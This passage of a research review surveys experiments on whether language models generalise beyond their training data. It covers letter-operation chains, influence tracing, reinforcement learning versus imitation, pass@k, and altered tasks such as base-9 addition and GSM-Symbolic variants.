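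| Training set | Tested on formulas varied in both | Tested on formulas varied in behaviour | Tested on formulas varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Varied in behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Varied in both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

In this experiment every kind of formula could occur in training, and only the frequencies changed between training and test. The model trained on both kinds of variety scored about 19% on every test set. The model trained for varied behaviour scored 30.5% on formulas varied in behaviour, but about 10% on the other test sets. The broadly trained model's advantage over the model trained for varied structure was smaller. Broad training made performance more even, but a developer who knew exactly which formulas users would want could have done better with a narrower training set.

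In a separate experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of the collection and tested them on the outer 20%. When the outer formulas had unfamiliar curves, the success rate stayed at 13.1%. When they had unfamiliar structures, it fell by about 30%, from 18.8% on unseen formulas inside the training region to 13.0% outside it. The models could use familiar kinds of formula to produce new curves, but were worse at writing new kinds of formula.

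Under such shifts, the formulas the models solved also tended to be closer to a training example than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval" rather than composition from first principles. But formulas far from the centre may be harder to write regardless of the training data. The models also solved 13% of the structurally unfamiliar formulas, none of which was in the training set, so they did more than look up stored answers.

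### New combinations of familiar steps

A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes, could help the model with new combinations by letting it do one familiar operation at a time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) on strings of letters, mainly with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model receives a string and two operations to apply in order, and writes the intermediate string before the final one.

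When the test used pairs of operations from the training data, every response was completely correct. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01% of responses were completely correct. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but nearly always got the final one wrong. Zhao and colleagues say the models used the most similar pair from training instead.

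In another test, they trained models only on "replace, then move" and asked for "move, then replace". The final string was always right and the intermediate one always wrong. The order of these operations doesn't affect the result (ABCD becomes OPQN either way), so a model could get the right answer by carrying out the pair it knew. Checking only the final answers would have wrongly suggested perfect generalisation. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that this kind of overlap explains many conflicting results in the field. Models trained only on final answers appear to handle new combinations when some of those combinations give the same results as ones in the training set, and the amount of overlap strongly predicts their scores.

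Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that resembles the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Ignoring sampling error, the expected test loss exceeds the average training loss by at most 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two distributions differ. For a pair that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is 2B, which is more than any loss can be. The theorem is therefore consistent with the models failing on the new pair, but it does not predict that they will.

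The blogger Sean Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the letter task is computation, not reasoning, because it has one correct path, whereas much of what reasoning models do is try an approach, notice a problem and change direction. He also complains that the paper makes no comparison with people, who rely on templates and often reason badly outside their own field. The point about changing direction is fair, and it limits what the experiment can show about a model working on a hard proof. The comparison with people helps his case less, since anyone who can move a letter to the end of a word once can do it twice.

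A more serious limitation is that the models had seen little variety. Training on three pairs made from two operations does little to teach a model that any operation can follow any other. In Li and Webb's experiment, a model with two rules usually relied on a shortcut, while one with ten usually did not. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned an unseen combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training. They take this as evidence that the models depend on similar examples, but it also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

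Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, work out when a model can combine familiar steps. They consider a model that has seen only single steps and applies the same one-step predictor repeatedly. Its error on a new multi-step task is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the single steps, and the constant does not depend on the number of steps. Intuitively, every failed chain has a first wrong step, and that step starts from a correct position. A model that gets 0.1% of steps wrong would fail on at most 2% of 20-step chains.

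This guarantee requires each step of the new task to look like a step from training. Zhao's models may not have met that condition, because their training included moving a letter as the second operation, but never with "move, move" in the prompt. In their own experiments, Liang and colleagues found that it was crucial for the model to write down the current state at each step. Models trained with such steps handled new and longer combinations, while models trained without intermediate steps did not. However, the experiments used Qwen3-4B, which was already pretrained, so part of the ability may have come from pretraining.

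Combining facts without writing anything down is harder, but here too the arrangement of the training data can be decisive. To name the mother of Ana's boss, a model needs to identify the boss and then the boss's mother. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports on an eight-layer model trained from scratch on artificial facts of this sort. Its accuracy on unseen combinations stayed near zero because it had not practised using the individual facts as the second step. Accuracy rose once the researchers also presented those facts in the format they would have in that step.

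### Longer problems

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to find shortest paths, then tested them on maps they had never seen and on routes longer than any in training. The models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on longer routes. The researchers attribute these failures to "recursive instability", which suggests that the procedure breaks down as the model applies it repeatedly. More computation at test time improved performance but did not fix the failures on longer routes. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend what the models could do beyond the limit set by the coverage of the training data.

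The same model can therefore look general or narrow depending on which test a researcher picks. Testing it on a new map changes every detail of the problem except its size. A longer route may use only familiar streets, but the model has to carry out its procedure for more steps than in any training example.

Models can fail when the length of the input changes, even if the change makes the problem easier. Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings, and the models failed on strings of three letters as well as five. The models often added or dropped letters to get back to four.

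Some models can solve longer problems than those they were trained on. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to follow links along a chain of 12 items. It received a reward only for the right final answer, and its training problems needed at most four steps, but it also solved test problems that needed up to 11. Each step repeats the same operation, and the model has to remember only its current position. To find a shortest path, a model also has to compare alternatives, so it has more to keep track of as the route grows.

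According to theoretical work that Voigt and colleagues cite, transformers extend to longer inputs only if a method that works at any length is simpler for them to represent than a shortcut tied to particular positions. A large vocabulary favoured the general rule in Li and Webb's experiment for a similar reason. But adding more short examples may not be enough to make a model handle longer inputs, because a shortcut may fit all of them.

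How well a model handles new problems also depends on the kind of worked solutions it trains on. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* describes models trained to find shortest paths in layered graphs. Some learned from the steps of an optimal, efficient algorithm, and others from longer solutions that included dead ends and backtracking. With the same total amount of training text, the models that saw backtracking did better on unseen graphs. Padding the solutions with arbitrary repetition did not help, so length alone does not explain the improvement. Examples of backtracking may teach a model how to recover from a poor choice, which examples without mistakes cannot do.

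### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

According to the theorems on world models, an agent that copes with enough different goals or changes must have learned how its environment works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed that narrower competence can be misleading evidence of such learning. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, which would normally suggest that they had learned the street map.

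The researchers then reconstructed the map that the models' routes implied. It contained streets that do not exist, some running in impossible directions across other streets. When the researchers added detours, the models' performance fell sharply. On an ordinary journey, a model could succeed by continuing familiar sequences of turns, but after a detour it needed a correct map to reach the destination. In this report's terms, the models had considerable knowledge of likely turns but much less ability to steer to a destination.

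Models trained on random journeys through the city recovered a more accurate map than models trained on efficient routes. Even a large set of efficient routes contains little information about where unusual turns lead.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues tested whether a transformer that could predict planets' orbits was using Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy if it was using Newton's law. But the forces it predicted fitted formulas that made no physical sense, and the formula changed with the sample of data.

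The result shows that excellent prediction on one question may not carry over to a closely related one, even when a single simple law answers both. It is not surprising that a model can predict orbits accurately without a concept of force, since people did so before Newton using Kepler's ellipses.

### What tiny models can say about large ones

One objection to all these experiments is that the models are too small. Goedecke argues that developers could not have built a reasoning model on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, because reasoning emerges only in more capable systems. He says the model in the mirage paper has about 600,000 weights and doubts that a model with billions would fail in the same ways.

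Zhao and colleagues saw similar patterns in models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, all trained from scratch. They found similar trends when they further trained two pretrained models on the letter tasks: Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion. These results weaken the objection that the models studied are too small. They are less informative about breadth of training, because the 3-billion-weight model was still trained only on letter puzzles, and further training on a narrow task may teach even a broad model narrow habits.

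Larger models are not always quicker to learn the general solution either. Li and Webb compared their usual model of 86 million weights with one of 530,000, using a vocabulary of 50 tokens. When each first reached high accuracy, the swap test worked 96% of the time in the small model and never in the large one. The large model had enough capacity to learn a statistical shortcut, and took about 6.5 times as long to develop the rule as to solve the task. Raventós and colleagues also found that their small model needed only 2,048 to 4,096 training rules before it began to generalise, far fewer than the larger one, though increasing the width of the larger model made no further difference.

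In Voigt's experiments, more computing power improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but the gap between the two grew. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again. Voigt and colleagues see this as a basic limit of the transformer design, which is a broad conclusion to draw from models with at most eight layers. Their models also wrote each formula directly, without the intermediate steps that current coding models use.

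The main argument for studying small models is that researchers know what was in the training data. Leading models often solve more than 90% of the problems in popular coding tests, and Voigt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because internet-scale training sets contain something close to almost any test problem. Neither they nor those who believe the scores reflect real invention can check this for a commercial model. With small models, researchers can determine how a given mix of data affects a given network, such as whether a few thousand more tasks make it stop memorising, but they cannot work out from these experiments how many tasks a model trained on trillions of words would need.

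## How the training of large models affects what transfers

Researchers can't design a language model's pretraining data as exactly as a set of letter puzzles, so they need other ways to study how training affects a model of useful size. If they have access to the pretraining data, they can estimate which documents contributed to a given answer. They can also train copies of a pretrained model in different ways and compare how the copies perform in new situations.

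### Tracing answers to pretraining documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model that solves a maths problem retrieves the answer from its training data or applies a method learned from that data. The study traces the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, back to the data they were trained on.

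The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. That would take a full training run for each document, so the researchers estimated the change with influence functions, a technique from statistics. They first had the model answer a question and calculated g, the direction in which its weights would have to move to make that answer more probable. Then, for each document, they calculated d, the direction in which training on it moves the weights. The estimate is:

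influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here H measures how quickly the error on the whole training set rises as the weights change, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes that would raise that error sharply. A document gets a positive score if training on it makes the answer more probable. Finally, the researchers divided each score by the amount of information in the answer, to make long and short answers comparable, and ranked the documents.

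H is far too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers used an approximation. To check it, they removed the highest-ranked documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model on the rest. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens). They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple maths questions. The maths questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

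For the factual questions, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. These rates might have been higher if the researchers had used all the training data instead of a sample, and if the models had known all the answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For the maths questions, the top 500 contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to some of the intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample.

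The passages that ranked highly for maths questions often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, they included a textbook exercise that gave the formula and a JavaScript function that computes the slope. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the passages that helped with factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. The researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the maths ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly did not find this pattern.

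This is good evidence that a model can learn a procedure from many documents and apply it to numbers it has not seen, but weaker evidence of anything broader. Influence scores mostly did not correlate between different kinds of maths question, so documents that helped with slopes generally did not help with equations. Code may be an exception, since it was influential for all three kinds.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the sample could have missed rare documents that mattered more than any they found. They think this is unlikely for sums as common as 7 − 4. Their results don't show whether it is also unlikely for harder problems, because they tested only kinds of maths that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

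### Imitation and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers can teach a model a task by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy worked examples token by token. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods on a Meta model with 11 billion weights.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model chose moves such as "north" and "southeast" in training, but had to use "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt included the new rule each time.

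The researchers also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Change in the test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
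| Names of moves, scenes as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Names of moves, scenes as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Imitation training lowered every score. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is especially notable because the model could follow the new rule before training and almost never did afterwards. Reinforcement learning raised every score, though in the card game with new values the model solved only about one problem in seven. The 91.8% is the share of individual moves the model got right. If mistakes were independent, a model with that accuracy would complete a ten-move route only about 43% of the time.

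Reinforcement learning worked only after the model had imitated some examples. Without that step, the model rambled and the grader could not find an answer to score. After too much imitation, however, the model fixed on the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not repair it. Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model had more chances to revise its answer after feedback. It raised the score under the new card values by about 6 points with ten chances per problem, compared with 0.5 points with one. The extra chances may have helped by letting the model practise recovering from its own mistakes, which Ross and Bagnell's analysis suggests an imitator doesn't learn to do.

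Later work disputes that imitation causes the failure. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of it to training with the same instructions every time, which lets the model ignore them. Varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut, much as a larger vocabulary did in Li and Webb's small models. Adding written-out reasoning helped with harder problems, such as making the target from five cards. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues did not train their models on long written-out reasoning.

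Comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation can also be unfair because the two methods use different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem worked as well on maths but less well on the other tasks. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers matched this with about 138,000 solutions, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers, imitation generalised about as well. The larger collections included more of the rarer solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tasks.

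Imitating a mixture of solutions from two models worked even better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of the solutions came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The imitator was therefore copying much of what that training had produced, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could have skipped it. Some of the differences may come from answer format rather than reasoning. Several of the models that imitated one solution per problem scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 10%, which suggests that they gave their answers in a form the grader did not accept.

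### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used *OMEGA*, a set of computer-generated maths problems, to test three kinds of generalisation, each defined by how the test problems differ from those in training. They used 40 templates to control how hard each problem was and which method it required. For each kind of generalisation, they trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems by reinforcement learning.

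*OMEGA* also trained the model on the two lowest levels of difficulty and tested it on higher ones. For example, the model might practise counting rectangles in an octagon and then have to count them in a twelve-sided figure. Dziri (2025), summarising *OMEGA* for the Allen Institute for AI, reports an average gain of 38 percentage points on familiar levels and 19 on moderately harder ones. In one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at familiar levels and reached 83% at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 points at familiar levels and 8 at harder ones. The benefit did not extend to every harder level. When the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, whether training had stopped at level 2 or level 4.

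One paper tested combined skills by training a model on two skills separately and then giving it problems that needed both. For example, a model trained to find common divisors and solve polynomials might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The gains were typically below 6 points. Another comparison in the same paper gives gains of 7.5 to 15 points for the original pairs of skills, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

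The failure to combine skills is less surprising when the model has hardly learned one of them. Training raised its accuracy at rotating polygons from 13% to 69%, but its accuracy at matching letter patterns rose only from 6% to 16%. Even if combining the two skills added no difficulty, the model would solve only about 11% (0.69 × 0.16) of problems that need both, assuming success at one is independent of success at the other.

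The test of new strategies used problems for which the practised method failed or took far too long. For example, a model that had learned to count words by listing cases might instead need to count all arrangements and subtract the invalid ones. Scores after training were often 0%. The only notable gain was 10 points on one set, where Sun and colleagues found that the model had used the old method on variants easy enough for it to work. Training raised accuracy on familiar matrix-rank problems by 56 points, but accuracy fell from 70% to 40% on those that needed a new strategy.

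That drop suggests the model lost some of its ability to use other strategies as it practised the familiar one. But it was trained on a narrow set of problems that rewarded a single approach. Training on thousands of different tasks is less likely to make a model rely on one method, so the result may not apply to the leading models.

### What pass@k measures

Since reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces, some researchers suspect that it makes existing abilities more frequent without adding any. They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

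pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, but a pass@256 of about 92%.

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower a model's score on the same test, depending on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each on 10% of attempts. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1, the success rate with one attempt per problem, rises from 10% to 45%. With seven attempts per problem, however, the original model has a 52% chance of solving each at least once, while the trained model averages 50%, because it almost always solves the first and never solves the second. With 100 attempts, the original model scores nearly 100% and the trained model still scores 50%.

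To estimate pass@k, researchers have the model make n attempts, count the successes, and calculate the fraction of possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate for pass@2 is 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. It covered maths, programming and problems involving images, mainly with models from the Qwen family. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models (those without the extra training) generally caught up or overtook them at large k. On one set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1% before reinforcement learning. These were 25.1% and 68.3% after 150 steps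 of training, and 28.3% and 63.9% after 450 steps.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where a wrong argument may end in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems and, for most of the problems, found at least one valid solution from the base model. A program is less likely to pass by luck because it has to satisfy a whole set of tests, and the results for programming were similar.

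Which measure matters depends on how the attempts will be used. A traveller wants one correct ticket, so pass@1 is closer to what she experiences. A railway that needs every booking to succeed would look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A high pass@k is of little use without a way to recognise the right answer, but a mathematician with proof-checking software can let a model try thousands of times and keep a proof that works, so a high pass@1,000 may be enough for her.

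No particular number of attempts, k, marks the limit of what a model can do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. They chose values of k up to 1,024 because these are practical to run.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of trained models come from the base model and do not exceed what the base model can already do. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

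Dziri cites work by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's accuracy by more than 10 points even when the rewards were random or wrong. A model cannot learn what is correct from such rewards, so the ability must have been there already. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that rewards based on the model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers strengthen its initial preferences, which helps only where those preferences are correct. However, rewards from checked answers bring in outside information, so this result does not settle what models can learn from them.

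The results from Yue and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion. On the competition problems, three of the six reinforcement learning methods had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model's 69.1%, and the best reached 69.7%. On an easier set, all six scored higher than the base model. These differences are too small to show new abilities, but they do not show a general loss either. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never solved.

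Yue and colleagues also found that imitation could extend the range of problems a model can solve. A Qwen model that learned from the long solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts k. This is the reverse of the slogan that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. It is probably because a stronger teacher supplies methods the student would almost never have tried, whereas in reinforcement learning the student has to find them itself.

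Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. Sun and colleagues cite its finding that the training helps most where the base model struggles, but they saw no such trend in their own experiments. When Yue and colleagues trained their model for more steps, its pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell. They left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake its base model.

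Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), argue that a model can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), found related evidence in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution may split the work evenly, as in (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), or nest one step inside another, as in 3 × (10 − (4 − 2)). They found that models trained by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than in training and use solution shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, even shapes first and remained unreliable on those with most of the nesting on the right.

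Several 2026 results suggest that training has to include some combinations of skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for a model to combine them. This may help explain the small gains in *OMEGA*, where the model practised each skill separately.

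*Select and Improve* (2026) narrows the condition further. Its models solved chains of algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to longer chains if the models had first imitated some two-part chains. It brought no improvement if they had imitated only single problems, even though they had the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with the work by Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a model can be rewarded for completing a chain only if it sometimes does so by chance, and how often it does depends on the model and the task.

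These results favour the view that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, provided that the model already has some success at combining them. They don't show that reinforcement learning can produce a strategy that the model has no trace of beforehand. *Composition-RL* also reports averages over eight attempts, not pass@k at large k, so its figures alone cannot rule out that the base models could already solve the longer chains occasionally.

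But for long tasks, making a model's existing abilities more reliable can have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem on 36% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost never have solved the whole problem in a practical number of attempts.

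Most of these experiments use problems with a checkable answer and no environment that responds to the model's actions. Yue and colleagues suggest that agents might learn more from reinforcement learning because they can try something, see what happens and revise their approach. The navigation results of Chu and colleagues are encouraging, since practice in New York greatly improved performance in other cities. But the task in those cities was still familiar, because the type of instruction and the available moves stayed the same.

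## Familiar tasks changed so that memory does not help

Outsiders cannot retrain the leading models or search their training data, but they can change a question and ask it again. Researchers take a task that a model does well and change either its surface (the names, numbers or wording) or one of its rules, while trying to keep it equally difficult. If the model has a general method, its score should stay about the same. If it relies on remembered cases, or on a procedure that only fits the usual version, its score should fall. With the booking assistant, researchers could change the surface by requesting an unfamiliar station, or change a rule by stating in the prompt that return tickets are no longer sold.

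### Addition in base 9

In everyday base 10 arithmetic, a column carries over when it reaches ten. In base 9 it carries over at nine, and there is no digit 9. Adding 57 and 36 in base 9 starts on the right, where 7 + 6 is thirteen. That is one nine and four left over, so the digit is 4 and 1 is carried. In the next column, 5 + 3 + 1 is nine, which is one nine with nothing left over, so the digit is 0 and 1 is carried again. The answer is 104. The same digits in base 10 give 93, which isn't a valid number in base 9. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

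In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to solve two-digit sums like this step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number follows a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). It got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

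How often a base appears in the training data explains GPT-4's scores better than difficulty does. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and hardly ever use 9 or 11. GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) than in base 9, and better in base 16 (74.0%) than in base 11 (56.5%). Base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, since its sums have more digits on average, but sums in base 8 are longer still, and base 8 is further from base 10.

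GPT-4 probably had a procedure for addition that worked on many sums it had never seen, but depended on the numbers being in base 10. It got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9. It could have been reciting stored answers to two-digit sums, because there are only 8,100 of them, but there are 81 million four-digit sums. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and those that did well on the usual versions tended to do better on the changed ones too.

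Worked examples in the prompt also removed most of the original drop, without any change to the model's weights. With 16 examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, and with a single example it scored 97.3% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that additional examples helped less and less.

Other changed rules had similar effects. GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time about whether a four-move chess opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than chance, although it could always identify the pieces' new positions. It predicted the output of programs in the Python programming language with 73.5% accuracy, but this fell to 24.8% for an invented version of Python that counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. All these results come from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

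### School mathematics

OpenAI's GSM8K, published in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, but the problems had been on the internet for three years. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept them private, to find out how much of the models' success came from contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data.

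The new problems were matched to the old ones in difficulty with unusual care. When 14 people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, they solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem from sets that also contained four old ones, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If a model does worse on the new problems, their difficulty therefore can't be the reason.

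The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems also tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had seen that text in training.

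Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not explain most of the models' ability. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers removed the test from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

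In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the old problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding clauses. One original problem asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. The harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings the price to $18. In a final set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. The table shows scores in percent for two small open models and three OpenAI models, including the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

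| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models do not reason formally but imitate steps from their training data. The second column supports this only weakly, because the changes are small for the better models and the paper concedes that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. The third column is ambiguous. The extra clauses add work, so the small models would have more chances to slip even if they were reasoning, and o1-preview hardly lost anything.

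The drops in the last column are too large to dismiss in this way. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis. o1-mini did the arithmetic correctly but subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The models may have learned that every number in a school word problem is meant to be used, which is nearly always true of textbook exercises. They would then still be relying on a familiar pattern, but one in how people write exercises.

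Some of these questions are also unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader may reasonably wonder why it is mentioned, and both o1 models subtracted the donated items before comparing. Another problem asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. There, o1-preview charged him last year's prices, which is plainly wrong.

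### Equivalent versions of one simple problem

When researchers compare an original problem with a changed one, the changed one may be harder. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, largely avoid this by comparing variations of one simple problem, which they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. The variations all have the same structure and difficulty.

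Many models with high scores on standard tests were almost never right, and they often defended their wrong answers with confident explanations. Other models did well on some versions and badly on others. The researchers also gave the models control problems in a similar form, which ruled out trouble with reading the sentences or handling the numbers as the cause.

Reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely between equivalent versions of a task. Such variation makes a model harder to rely on even when its average accuracy is good. If a model is right 95% of the time with one set of numbers and 45% of the time with another, a user who knows only its 70% average can't tell which rate applies to her case. The paper appeared in 2026, but both reasoning models it names are much older, so the size of the variation may be different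 in current models.

### Programming languages that few people use

In 2026, tests of this sort could still produce very large drops in scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. In the language Shakespeare, for example, a program is written as a play. The prompt included the documentation for the language.

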